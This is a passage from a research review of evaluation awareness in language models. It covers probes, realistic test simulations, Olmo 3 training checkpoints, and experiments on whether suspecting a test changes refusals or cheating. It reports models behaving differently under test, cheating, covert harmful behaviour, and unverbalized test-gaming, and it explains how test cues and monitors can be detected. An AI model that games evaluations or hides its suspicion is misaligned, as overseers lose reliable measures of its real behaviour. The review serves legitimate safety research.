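| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe labelled nearly all the rewritten messages as evaluations and missed every evaluation prompt that looked casual. Rewriting messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout, not style. Probes at the other layers gave similar results. The models' own judgments have the same weakness, since Nayan and colleagues found that some models called almost anything in a benchmark's format a test.

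After training on all four kinds of prompt, the probe classified most of them correctly regardless of format. Nayan and colleagues describe what it recovered as a genuine signal of context. That may be too generous, because all the real-use prompts came from one collection of ChatGPT conversations and the probe could have learned what people typically ask about there. The opening line of an everyday conversation also contains little that could reveal its use as a test. Devbunova concedes that some of her prompts are only stand-ins for real ones, and she tested a single model. Neither probe labelled any of 920 prompts from safety benchmarks as an evaluation, so whatever signal survived the control did not extend to those benchmarks.

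Her result shows that a high score from a probe trained in the usual way is poor evidence of evaluation awareness. It doesn't show that models lack that awareness, and she doesn't claim that it does.

Some probes, like the one Heidari and colleagues made, are built from pairs of prompts, one announcing a test and the other announcing real use. They avoid some of this problem because the task can stay the same in both prompts, but their results depend on how the announcement is worded. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) combined several ways of announcing an evaluation with several ways of announcing real use, and put the same tasks after each. The choice of wording determined whether evaluation awareness appeared to rise or fall with model size. Surface features of the prompts used to score such probes also largely predicted which prompts were evaluations, so a direction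 built to contain no information about evaluation could recover much of each published score.

### Building a more convincing test

AISI has tried to remove the cues from a staged task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) started with Petri, an open-source program in which one model plays the users and computer systems that another model deals with. They found that Petri often produced implausible tools and obviously fake results, so they built a closer imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by studying the requests it actually sends.

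To check whether the simulation was convincing, they collected records of AISI staff using Claude Code, summarized the tasks and ran the same tasks in the simulation. They then showed Claude models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was more likely to be an evaluation. The best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. The models' apparent skill at recognizing tests mostly disappeared when the tasks were ordinary and the simulation was realistic.

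When the researchers changed the tasks in the same simulation to give models a chance to sabotage AI safety research, all the models they compared again judged the simulated transcripts to be more like evaluations than the real ones. The setting was as convincing as before, so the models were probably responding to the task itself.

Souly and colleagues point out that this kind of suspicion may be unavoidable, because developers probably don't yet use models for many of the high-stakes tasks they need to test. The test may still be a reasonable guide to a model's behaviour, because the model would probably be just as suspicious if a developer later gave it the same work for real.

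### Why someone still has to learn to use the cues

The main reply to the flawed-test view is that a cue has no effect on a reader who can't use it. Chandak and colleagues showed that MMLU's options contain enough information for a trained model to score 39% without the questions. Yet the Pythia models scored no better than guessing on MMLU even with the questions, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found. The cues were there, but Pythia didn't benefit from them. (It may have been unable to give its answers in the multiple-choice format, but that too is something a model has to learn.)

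Training can also change how well a model uses the cues, even when the test and the starting model stay the same. Without special training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on the choices-only version of MMLU-Pro, already well above chance. After Chandak and colleagues trained it on other questions from the same benchmark, it got 41%. The model could already read competently before this training, but it used only some of the cues and missed many more. The training was much more focused than anything a model would normally get, so the result shows that models can learn to use cues, but not which ordinary stage of training teaches them to.

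Supporters of the flawed-test view can answer that a model may need to learn only general competence. Larger models tended to do better on the choices-only tests of 2024, and working out a missing question takes knowledge and reasoning that are useful far beyond exams. This answer fits the more impressive strategies well, but not the 18 points that Qwen3-4B gained from practice on one benchmark's options, since that practice is unlikely to have made it much more competent at anything else.

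The 1972 experiment suggests a way to tell whether a model's skill at exploiting faulty questions comes from general competence or from a particular stage of training. Researchers could write a sound and a faulty version of each question and give both to every checkpoint of the model. The difference in scores would measure how much the model gained from the faults. If that difference grew no faster than the score on the sound questions, general competence could explain it. A sudden jump during one stage would point to something the model learned in that stage.

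Evaluation awareness has already been compared across models on the same tests. On one fixed set of tests, the share of runs in which o3 wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose tenfold during reinforcement learning. Poor staging could explain why the tests contained clues, but not why later checkpoints mentioned that possibility more often.

Souly and colleagues at AISI compared two finished models across their sabotage scenarios. When the models reasoned first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases, and the pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Both models had the same cues available, and when the researchers asked directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling these scenarios from real use.

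## When recognition appears in Olmo 3's training

Two studies from 2026 used Olmo 3's public checkpoints to find out when in training the model begins to distinguish tests from ordinary use, and when it begins to write that it may be in a test. Comparing finished models, as Souly and colleagues did with Claude, can't show when in training the models began to differ.

### How the Allen Institute trained the model

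*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of the model's training. The model comes in two sizes, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Both studies used the checkpoints that lead up to Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons in writing before it answers. The amounts below are for the 32B model.

| Stage | Amount | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | Web pages, scientific papers, code |
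| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens, in each of two runs that the developers then averaged | A selected mix (below) |
| Long-context stage | 100 billion tokens | Mid-training text and long scientific papers |
| SFT | 2.25 million examples | Answers with reasoning, written by other models |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs | Answers by a strong and a weak model |
| RLVR | 750 steps for Olmo 3, 2,300 for Olmo 3.1 | About 105,000 prompts |

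The training text starts to look like tests in mid-training:

| Material | Share of mid-training tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages and scientific papers | 32% |
| Code | 20% |
| Mathematics | 19% |
| Questions and answers | 14% |
| Written reasoning by other models | 8% |
| Instructions with answers | 6% |

The largest set of questions began as Reddit threads, which GPT-4o mini rewrote as multiple-choice questions in seven formats. The developers tested this set in a short run of 10 billion tokens, and the model scored 58.8 on MMLU when the set made up half of the text and 55.6 when all the text came from the web. This is a clear case of what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task. The developers did remove text that matched their own benchmarks, including some complete test sets.

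The long-context stage prepares the model for documents of up to about 65,000 tokens, eight times the earlier limit. Two thirds of its text is the mid-training mix again. The rest is long scientific papers, and into some of these the developers inserted exercises written by an older Olmo model. The exercises take the form of school quizzes, game shows, flashcards and lists of true or false claims, among others. (That may be why Olmo 3 7B mastered true-or-false questions only at this stage, as Elhelo and colleagues found.)

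DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers to the safety prompts in the SFT data, which make up about 86,000 examples, or 4% of the total. For DPO, the developers took every chosen answer from Qwen3 32B and every rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. They had found that training Olmo 3 to copy more of Qwen3 32B's answers made it worse, but that it could still learn from the contrast between a good answer and a bad one.

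The RLVR prompts cover mathematics, coding, following precise instructions, and general chat. Programs check the first three, and Qwen3 32B grades the chat. Safety is not one of the categories, although a few safety prompts may be among the 7,129 prompts from Tülu 3, an older instruction dataset. Olmo 3.1 Think comes from continuing the same 32B run on the same data.

### What the model writes at each stage

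In June 2026, two researchers published a count of how often the 32B model mentioned testing at each stage of its training. (The 21% figure for DeepSeek-R1's answers comes from the same work.) They used 444 harmful or adversarial requests, 100 from each of four safety benchmarks and 44 from a fifth, AgentHarm. The model answered each request eight times. GPT-5 mini then read the reasoning and counted a response if it could quote a passage in which the 32B model considered that it might be under evaluation.

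| Stage | Responses that mention a possible test |
|---|---|
| Last pretraining checkpoint | About 1.2% |
| Released base model | About 15% |
| SFT | High by step 1,000, then a slight decline |
| DPO | Sharply lower |
| RLVR, step 50 to step 2,300 | Up by about 1.5 times on average |

The earliest pretraining checkpoints could not produce reasoning in the required format, so it means little that they didn't mention tests. By the last one, 68% of responses contained reasoning in that format, and the model still hardly ever mentioned a test. The researchers sampled only five checkpoints from this stage, which is few, given that *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that Olmo 3 switches back and forth between ways of responding as pretraining goes on. Its 32B checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens, for example, generalized better than the one at 4.9 trillion. But such a change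 would have to be very large to raise 1.2% to anything like the later rates.

During RLVR the rate rose on all five benchmarks. It rose most on Fortress, by a factor of 2 to 2.5, though Fortress drew the fewest remarks overall, probably because its requests come with realistic context. Each benchmark's rate at a checkpoint is about as precise as a rate from 200 independent responses, so if the measured rate is 20%, the true rate could easily be 15% or 25%. But the five rates tended to rise and fall together from one checkpoint to the next. Chance errors on separate sets of prompts wouldn't move together, so the model's general tendency to raise the possibility was probably changing.

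Researchers at AISI and the interpretability company Goodfire found that remarks about testing nearly doubled between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, which differ only in the length of the RLVR run. The developers added no new example answers, so copying can't explain the increase. This is some of the best public evidence for the reinforcement learning view, and it also matches what OpenAI saw in o3.

The kind of awareness that increased is less clear. In some of the reasoning that the judge counted, the model raises the possibility that the user is joking or probing the AI's limits, then concludes that it should refuse either way. Someone who asks a chatbot for bomb-making instructions just to see what happens is in a sense testing it, but this is also ordinary use of a public chatbot. A model that identifies this possibility hasn't necessarily recognized a benchmark.

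### Copying explains SFT but not DPO

To find out why the rate changed, the two researchers ran the same judge on the training answers to 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO data. The judge flagged remarks about testing in 21% of the SFT answers, 8% of the preferred DPO answers and 1.6% of the rejected ones.

The 21% fits the SFT result well. If it holds for all 86,000 safety examples, about 18,000 of the SFT answers contain such a remark. That is under 1% of the whole dataset, but the remarks are concentrated in answers to the kind of prompt the study used. A model that copies these answers should quickly approach the 21% rate and then level off.

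The fall in the rate during DPO is harder to explain, because DPO trains on the difference between chosen and rejected answers, and the chosen answers contain five times as many remarks as the rejected ones. The researchers suggested that the rate fell because the chosen answers, at 8%, contain fewer remarks than the SFT answers did. That would be right if the developers had trained the model to copy the chosen answers.

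A simplified model shows what this difference should do. Treat the remark as an independent yes-or-no feature of each answer, which the model produces with probability p, and ignore everything else in the answers. When both answers in a pair contain the remark, or neither does, the DPO margin is zero and the pair teaches nothing. When only the chosen answer contains it, the margin is

δ = logit(p) − logit(p_ref), where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p))

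and p_ref is the model's rate before DPO. When only the rejected answer contains it, the margin is −δ. Let c be the rate among chosen answers and r the rate among rejected ones. The average loss from the pairs that matter is

−c(1 − r) × log σ(βδ) − r(1 − c) × log σ(−βδ)

This is lowest when σ(βδ) equals the first kind of pair's share of the two kinds together, which gives

βδ = logit(c) − logit(r) = logit(0.08) − logit(0.016) ≈ 1.68

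At the optimum, then, the log-odds of the remark have risen by 1.68/β. With β = 5, the value the Allen Institute used, a model that started out making the remark in 20% of its answers would end up making it in about 26%. The starting rate affects the final rate but not the direction of the change, so even a model that started at 90% would make the remark more often.

The fall must come from something the simple model leaves out, because its wrong prediction doesn't depend on the assumption of independence. The remark appears in 8% of chosen answers and 1.6% of rejected ones. However the remarks are distributed over the pairs, those with the remark only in the chosen answer must therefore outnumber those with it only in the rejected answer by 6.4% of all pairs.

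One candidate is length. Olmo 3's version of DPO divides each answer's log-probability ratio by the number of tokens in the answer. If L_c and L_r are the typical lengths of chosen and rejected answers, the push on the remark's log-odds at the start of training is proportional to

(c − p)/L_c − (r − p)/L_r

p cancels only when the chosen and rejected answers are equally long, in which case the push is upward, as before. For a model that starts at 20%, the expression is −0.12/L_c + 0.184/L_r, which is negative if the rejected answers are more than about 1.5 times as long as the chosen ones. The researchers' explanation would then be partly right, because the chosen answers' low rate would pull the model's rate down. The preference data are public, so anyone could measure the lengths.

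Alternatively, the remark may have become less common as a side effect of training against another habit. DPO acts on whole answers, making the model more like Qwen3 32B and less like Qwen3 0.6B wherever the two differ. If the remark tends to accompany a habit more common in the small model, such as hesitating over what the user wants, training against that habit could suppress the remark too. Only about 6% of the DPO prompts concern safety, so most of the training could have changed how the model reasons without involving harmful requests.

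The 32B model's scores on two other tests also fall after DPO and then rise. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, Ettinger and colleagues report scores of 83.9 after SFT, 80.6 after DPO, 89.0 for Olmo 3 and 93.8 for Olmo 3.1. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how well the model tells sound descriptions of a source's methods from incoherent ones, and reports 0.44, 0.39, 0.53 and 0.61 for the same four stages. Neither test concerns evaluation awareness. DPO may have made the model slightly less attentive to the details of a prompt and RLVR more attentive, with remarks about testing falling and rising as a side effect.

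### What the activations show

In August 2026, Heidari and colleagues applied their linear probes to the same checkpoints for both model sizes. The probes already worked on the base models and improved mainly during supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

The researchers also used cosine similarity to check whether the probe's direction stays the same from stage to stage. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. It was at least 0.998 between any two of the SFT, DPO and Think checkpoints. Between the base model and the later checkpoints, it was only 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B model. They conclude that SFT is critical in shaping how the model represents evaluation, and that the later stages preserve that representation.

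The direction may have stayed stable in the later stages simply because DPO used a learning rate several hundred times lower than SFT did, which probably left most directions in the model almost unchanged, whatever they represent. Heidari and colleagues would need the same measurement for an unrelated property to show that this direction is unusually stable.

The change at SFT may not be specific to evaluation either. The probe uses the activations at the last token of a prompt in the model's chat format, and the Allen Institute kept that format's special markers out of the training data until SFT. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model learning to process the chat format. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found the same pattern in OLMo 2 7B, from the previous generation, when it probed whether the model kept track of information given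 earlier in the prompt. Probe accuracy jumped from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then levelled off. The paper warns that such a jump does not establish which training stage formed the representation.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) similarly distinguishes what a model represents from what it uses when it answers. Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not. In two models with a public checkpoint for every training stage, how the models used this information in their answers changed mainly during SFT. If evaluation awareness works similarly, models learn much of the ability to tell tests from chats in pretraining, and SFT changes what they do with it.

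### From activations to words

Heidari and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 grade 3,000 responses to MASK prompts at each stage, on their scale from 0 (no awareness) to 3. They then graded the same responses from 0 to 100, using a second prompt that barely defined what the numbers meant. The table shows the share of responses that scored above zero.

| Stage | 7B, strict judge | 32B, strict judge | 7B, loose judge | 32B, loose judge |
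|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% | 9.2% | 14.9% |
| SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% | 66.8% | 63.9% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% | 58.4% | 56.7% |
| Think | 3.2% | 6.1% | 57.6% | 59.8% |

The loose judge gave most of its high scores to responses in which the model reasoned about its assigned role or instructions, such as reminding itself to answer only yes or no, and not about being tested. The researchers read 80 responses from four reasoning models that the loose judge had scored at 75 or more and the strict one at 0, and only four mentioned evaluation. Changing the judge's instructions had multiplied the measured rate by between 10 and 23, depending on the checkpoint, so comparing rates from different studies tells us little unless their judges match.

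In the strict judge's figures for the 32B model, the whole rise after the base model comes from responses that scored 1, for "weak or ambiguous" signs. About 16 of the base model's 3,000 responses scored 2 or 3, compared with two after SFT and four after each later stage. Clear statements about being evaluated were therefore rare at every stage, and post-training did not make them more common. In one example that scored 1, a recruiter asked Olmo 3 32B for a second time whether a woman named Lori was involved in exam rigging. The model wrote in its reasoning that "the user might be testing consistency here", which is a sensible thought about someone who has just repeated a question.

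The probe predicted such remarks as poorly here as in the other models. At its best layer in Olmo 3 7B Think, its correlation with the judge's scores was 0.16, compared with 0.12 for the best random direction. In the 32B model, a random direction did better than the probe. The correlation was just as weak at the earlier checkpoints.

Pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed what the models wrote. In the 7B model, the effect grew with each stage of training, and in the Think version it raised the average grade by up to 0.7 points on the scale from 0 to 3. At 32B, the effect was strongest in the base model, weakened after SFT, and partly recovered in the Think version, where it reached about 0.2 points. The strongest effect at 32B was smaller than the lowest peak at any stage of the 7B model. The abstract's statement that steering becomes more pronounced at every successive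 stage is therefore true only of the 7B model.

The comparison between sizes is not quite fair because Heidari and colleagues tried layers 0 to 28 in the 7B model but only layers 22 to 40 in the much deeper 32B model. They may have missed the layers where steering works best. Still, the U-shaped pattern within the 32B model comes from the same layers at every stage, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that each stage strengthens the link between recognizing a test and talking about it.

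### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies found more remarks about testing after SFT than in the base model, and more at the end of RLVR than after DPO. Their results differ on how DPO affected the 32B model.

| | June 2026 study | Heidari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 444 harmful or adversarial requests | 1,000 prompts that put the model under pressure to lie |
| Responses per prompt | 8 | 3 |
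| Judge | GPT-5 mini, quoting a passage | GPT-5.4, choosing the lower grade if unsure |
| 32B model after DPO | Sharp fall | 3.4% to 3.8% |
| 7B model after DPO | Not tested | 3.7% to 2.5% |

The rise from 3.4% to 3.8% in the 32B model is well within chance, so Heidari and colleagues' result is best read as no change. The fall in the 7B model is larger, but it could also be due to chance if the three responses to each prompt tend to be similar. With rates this low, they could easily have missed a moderate effect of DPO, but they should have seen a sharp fall like the one in the June study.

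The difference most likely comes from the prompts. Harmful requests closely resemble the safety prompts in the SFT data, where DeepSeek-R1's answers often mention a test. SFT could therefore have taught Olmo 3 a habit of mentioning tests when it receives harmful requests, which DPO then weakened. A MASK prompt usually gives the model a job, such as speaking for a supermarket that is closing, and a reason to mislead someone. If the habit hardly carried over to such prompts, DPO had little to remove.

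The studies also differ in how much reasoning they covered. Heidari and colleagues cut every response off at 1,024 tokens. Olmo 3's reasoning can be far longer, averaging over 10,000 tokens on its RLVR problems, so they would have missed any remark that came late. Responses also got longer during RLVR, which gives a model more opportunities to mention a test. But the 32B model's rate still rose from 3.8% after DPO to 6.1% after RLVR with the same limit at every checkpoint, so longer reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

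### The jump before fine-tuning

The June study reports a difference between two checkpoints that may matter more than the disagreement about DPO. At the last pretraining checkpoint, about 1.2% of the model's reasoning mentioned a possible test. In the released base model, where SFT starts, the average was about 15%. If both numbers are right, the rate had risen most of the way to DeepSeek-R1's 21% before the model saw any SFT examples.

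One of the researchers said that the published results use GPT-5 mini as the judge throughout, which would rule out the simplest explanation, a change of judge. A note in the study's public code listed different judges for these two measurements, but the researcher said it was out of date. The remaining possible causes are the two training stages between the checkpoints, mid-training and the long-context stage.

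A reader of the study had Anthropic's Claude Fable rerun the code on the checkpoints after mid-training and after the long-context stage, and reported that the long-context stage accounts for most of the jump. Mid-training would seem the more likely source, since it introduces reasoning written by other models, and some of that reasoning could mention tests. The result is informal and was published without figures, and nobody seems to have followed it up.

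If it holds, there are several possible reasons. The long-context stage repeats about 66 billion tokens of the mid-training mix, and the model may have needed a second pass to pick up a habit from the reasoning in it. The quizzes and game shows may have taught the model to see more prompts as questions that someone is scoring. The model may also have become able to reason at greater length, which leaves more room for asides about the user's motives. The released 32B model is also an average of the last three checkpoints from this stage, and averaging can change a model's behaviour in ways that can't be traced to any particular text.

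Heidari and colleagues tested the same released base model and found signs of awareness in only 0.9% of its responses. They let the model answer directly, whereas the June study had it reason in the format of a reasoning model and counted remarks in that reasoning. Thinking through why a stranger wants to break into a bank may well raise the possibility of a test, and a direct answer skips that step. So the 15% may reflect a habit that the base model has only when a prompt makes it reason. This would be another case of an ability that the model has before post-training but rarely uses.

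Both mixes are public, so the easiest next step is to search them. A count of remarks about testing in the mid-training reasoning, like the count for the SFT and DPO answers, would show whether there were any such remarks for the model to copy.

### What only retraining can show

Even a complete set of checkpoints can't isolate a cause, because several things change between stages. SFT introduces new prompts, DeepSeek-R1's remarks, the chat format and a new learning rate. RLVR always starts from a model that has been through DPO, so the rise during RLVR might partly be a recovery of whatever DPO suppressed. The developers also haven't released the model's attempts from RLVR, so outside researchers can't check whether attempts that mention a grader or a test earned more reward.

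To separate these causes, researchers could retrain the model with one thing changed each time. For SFT, they could remove the roughly 18,000 answers that mention a test, or rewrite them without the remark. If the rate still rose, copying the remark could not be the main cause. For DPO, they could match the chosen and rejected answers in length. For the long-context stage, they could leave out the quizzes, or replace the repeated mid-training text with ordinary web pages.

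Experiments of this kind are practical. Laubrock changed how a model judged who had written a text by adding 2,000 correctly labelled examples to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed on chat messages. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) took a treated and a control version of an OLMo 2 model through SFT, DPO and RLVR with the Allen Institute's own scripts, to study how to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. Ettinger and colleagues say that the 32B model's long-context stage took about a day on 1,024 processors. At their price of $2 per processor-hour, repeating that stage would cost about $50,000, and much less for the 7B model.

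cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* is a public rerun of the first 100 steps of SFT, with checkpoints every 25 steps, made to trace when remarks about testing appear. It uses the original data in the original order, so it can date the rise more precisely but can't show which examples caused it. No one seems to have published a similar study of another fully open model, such as the Swiss model Apertus, whose developers also release checkpoints and data, so the evidence for a rise, a fall and another rise comes from one family of models, trained on one set of borrowed answers.

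The Allen Institute also released Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a group of 7B models that allow a useful comparison without any retraining. They went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT or DPO in between, and there are separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. If these models mentioned tests more often as training went on, DeepSeek-R1's example answers could not be the cause, though the reasoning in the base model's mid-training data still could be. If the increase appeared only in some versions, it would show which kind of grader leads to it.

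## Whether recognizing a test changes what a model does

To game a test, a model has to recognize it and also behave differently as a result. It could learn the second at a different stage of training, or never. Similarly, Stricker found that people's skill at judging which answers look good was mostly unrelated to their skill at faking them.

Pretraining could teach a model to recognize tests, since predicting text about tests requires learning what they look like. It is less clear what would teach a model to act on that recognition. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores every attempt, so the reward can't depend on how the model behaves when nobody is checking. This training can teach a model to look for signs of what the grader rewards. But if the model then behaves differently in tests and in real use, the difference must come from how that lesson generalizes or from another source,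 such as text about how AI models behave when people test them.

### How pooling prompts can create an effect

Comparing runs in which the model mentions a possible test with runs in which it doesn't is an obvious but unreliable way to look for gaming. The prompts that look most like safety tests are often the most blatantly harmful, and a model would refuse many of them anyway.

Suppose a model answers each of two prompts 100 times. One bluntly asks for bomb-making instructions, and the other is a chemistry question with a plausible backstory.

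| Prompt | Refusals when the model mentions a test | Refusals when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb-making instructions | 36 of 40 (90%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Chemistry question | 2 of 10 (20%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Both together | 38 of 50 (76%) | 72 of 150 (48%) |

For each prompt, the model refuses equally often whether or not it mentions a test. Pooling the prompts still produces a gap of 28 percentage points in refusal rates, because the bomb prompt accounts for 80% of the runs that mention a test and 40% of those that don't.

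Comparing runs of the same prompt removes this problem, but differences between the runs can still be misleading. For example, focusing on an odd phrase in the request may lead the model both to identify the request as a possible test and to refuse it, without the first causing the second.

### Do runs that mention a test refuse more often?

Aranguri and Bloom's 2026 study for Goodfire and AISI, which found that remarks about testing nearly doubled from Olmo 3 to Olmo 3.1, also measured refusals. Across about 19 benchmarks, models mentioned a possible test in roughly 3% to 6% of runs. In those runs, they refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than in the rest.

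Even if the remarks caused the whole difference, they would barely affect the average score. Using the highest figures, 6% of runs with a remark and an 18-point difference in refusals, the overall refusal rate would rise by 0.06 × 18, or about 1.1 points. The effect could be much larger on a benchmark where the model mentions a test in half the runs.

To find out whether remarks about testing cause refusals, Aranguri and Bloom had Kimi K2.5 continue its reasoning on prompts from Fortress, a set of harmful requests with realistic context. They compared continuations that started just before such a remark with those that started just after it. Both had the same prompt and earlier reasoning, so the choice of prompt or an odd phrase the model noticed earlier can't explain a difference. Aranguri notes in later work that the remarks increased refusals.

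The two researchers who counted Olmo 3's remarks in June 2026 also compared refusals within each prompt across the model's training, using only the Fortress prompts that had produced both kinds of run. The gap in refusals seemed to grow during RLVR, though it varied widely between checkpoints. SFT had no clear effect on the gap.

We should expect that much variation with eight responses per prompt. If 20 prompts qualified at some checkpoint, and the model had mentioned a test once on each, the refusal rate for those runs would be based on 20 responses and could easily be off by 20 points. The result is compatible with the idea that RLVR teaches a model to act on its suspicions, but isn't strong evidence for it.

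### Adding and removing the remarks

Another team looked for the same effect in eight open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, and found very little. The team used 500 items from each of four benchmarks, covering safety, alignment (choices in which misbehaving would help the model reach a goal), moral dilemmas and political opinions. They made three comparisons:

- They ran each prompt ten times and compared the runs that mentioned a test with those that didn't.
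- They inserted a sentence about being tested into reasoning that had none, either at the start or about a third of the way through. As a control, they inserted sentences in which the model reflected on its own thinking without mentioning tests.
- They cut the reasoning off before its first remark about testing and had the model continue until it finished without one. As a control, they had it continue from just after the remark.

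The change in the model's answers was measured with Cohen's ω, for which 0.1 is conventionally a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. Inserting a sentence a third of the way through had almost no effect on any benchmark (0.06 at most). Removing the model's own remarks had an effect of up to 0.12. The unaltered runs differed by at most 3.7 percentage points, mainly on safety. On the alignment benchmark, no comparison showed a shift in any model.

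On the political questions, a sentence at the start of the reasoning moved answers 11.3 points toward taking no side, while the same kind of sentence a third of the way through had almost no effect. The researchers infer that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards. If so, the remark would often be a by-product of the decision.

Some individual models changed more than the averages show. Inserted sentences moved gpt-oss-120b 26.1 points toward left-leaning answers, while other models that moved on these questions became less committal, so the shifts partly cancelled out. In the two-prompt example, by contrast, pooling created an effect. On safety, most of the change came from Qwen3-32B.

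It is harder to explain why Kimi K2.5 responded to such remarks in one study but hardly at all in the other. The models in the second study rarely gave harmful answers, so suspecting a test could not make them much safer. Kimi may have had more room to improve on Fortress, because its prompts are written to get past a model's defences.

Evidence from leading companies' models is less reassuring. Hobbhahn reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when one added line identified the task as a benchmark, which also suggests gaming. But suspicion doesn't always go with better behaviour. When o3 did more metagaming, it took more misaligned actions on one test and fewer on another.

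### Suspicion that the model doesn't write down

If a model can suspect a test without saying so, the runs that don't mention one are a poor control group. Aranguri estimated how close a model comes to voicing this suspicion. At each sentence break in the reasoning, he calculated the probability that the model would write "The user might be testing" next, by multiplying the probabilities of the phrase's words, each given the words before it. A run's score is the highest of these probabilities.

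Whether a run mentioned a test explained only 0.4% of the variation in Kimi K2.5's scores on Fortress, while whether the prompt led to a mention in any of 100 runs explained 24.9%. So on a given prompt, the model was about as inclined to mention a test in runs where it didn't as in runs where it did.

Within-prompt comparisons therefore can't measure the effect of suspicion if the model is equally suspicious in both groups of runs, because the effect is the same in both and cancels out. In that case, they measure only the effect of writing the suspicion down, which could be tiny even if the model behaves quite differently in tests. Removing a remark has the same limitation. In the study of eight models, most kept producing new remarks after the researchers cut the first one, often until the limit of 20 attempts.

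Aranguri's measure also has a weakness, because a model can be ready to write a sentence without believing it. The measure separated Fortress prompts from real ChatGPT conversations with an AUROC of 0.79 after a single run, but Fortress prompts are also far more harmful than typical conversations, and the measure may partly reflect that difference in harmfulness.

Models trained to behave differently in tests can continue to do so without any detectable mention of a test in their reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use Python type hints more often in tests than in ordinary use, then resampled the reasoning until it contained no such mention. A version of Nemotron still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller Qwen3.5 model used them 65.3 points more often.

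These models were deliberately trained to behave this way, so they show that the behaviour is possible but not that it is common. They also differ from each other. In the similar models that Tim Hua and colleagues trained, nearly all the extra type hints came with a written remark about testing, unless the model had to answer without reasoning first. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* suggests that such remarks may still matter, because in another specially trained model, writing down the suspicion of being tested reinforced the change in behaviour.

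### Switching off the neurons behind the remarks

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried to separate a model's remarks about being tested from whatever underlies them. A neuron is a number that the model computes in one layer and that contributes to later layers. The researchers looked for neurons whose values in sentences mentioning a test differed from their values in the rest of the same reasoning. They fixed each of 5,000 such neurons at its average value from the other sentences.

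In the main experiments, between 12.6% and 51.8% of runs mentioned a test without the intervention, depending on the model and benchmark. With it, 1.4% or less did. Fixing random neurons instead had little effect. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, the intervention also made refusals less common, even among runs that had not mentioned a test. The reduction in mentions of a test explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals.

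Many of these neurons also push the model directly toward refusing, so the rest may not all be due to unwritten suspicion. When Feng and colleagues left that push intact and suppressed everything else the neurons did, they recovered about half of the lost refusals. In earlier experiments that altered a model's activations, researchers may also have mistaken a direct effect on refusal for an effect of awareness. Unwritten suspicion could account for much of what remains, but so could anything else the neurons do.

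Feng and colleagues also counted remarks in Olmo 3's checkpoints, using two sets of harmful requests. The rate was similar after SFT and DPO and substantially higher after RLVR. The rise during RLVR agrees with both earlier studies of Olmo 3. The June study also used harmful requests but found a sharp fall at DPO, so the requests are less likely to explain that fall. A difference in what was counted may explain it better, because Feng and colleagues used the same judge model, GPT-5 mini, but counted only remarks that it classified as being about a test.

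### What the model thinks the test is for

"They are testing whether I can follow instructions" and "they are testing whether I will refuse" are both evaluation awareness, but they suggest different ways to pass. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, separated the two in Qwen3-32B's reasoning. They ran the model 500 times on each of the 55 Fortress prompts that drew the most remarks about testing.

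| What the model thinks the user is testing | Refusals, all runs pooled | Refusals, average of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of a test | 34.7% | 38.8% |
| Its abilities | 42.6% | 48.7% |
| Its limits | 79.8% | 73.6% |
| Both | 54.1% | 59.0% |
| Something unspecified | 77.2% | 69.8% |

On the same prompts, the model's compliance rate was 32 percentage points higher when it interpreted the user as testing its abilities than when it interpreted the user as testing its limits. The gap grew to 46 points when Zhuang and Aranguri pushed the model's activations toward evaluation awareness, and shrank to 24 points when they pushed them away from it.

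The model refused more often with either kind of remark than when it didn't mention a test. Zhuang and Aranguri describe the two kinds as having opposite relationships with refusal, which is true only when they are compared with each other. The table also shows some of the distortion from pooling, since the gap between "its limits" and no mention shrinks from 45 points to 35 when every prompt counts equally.

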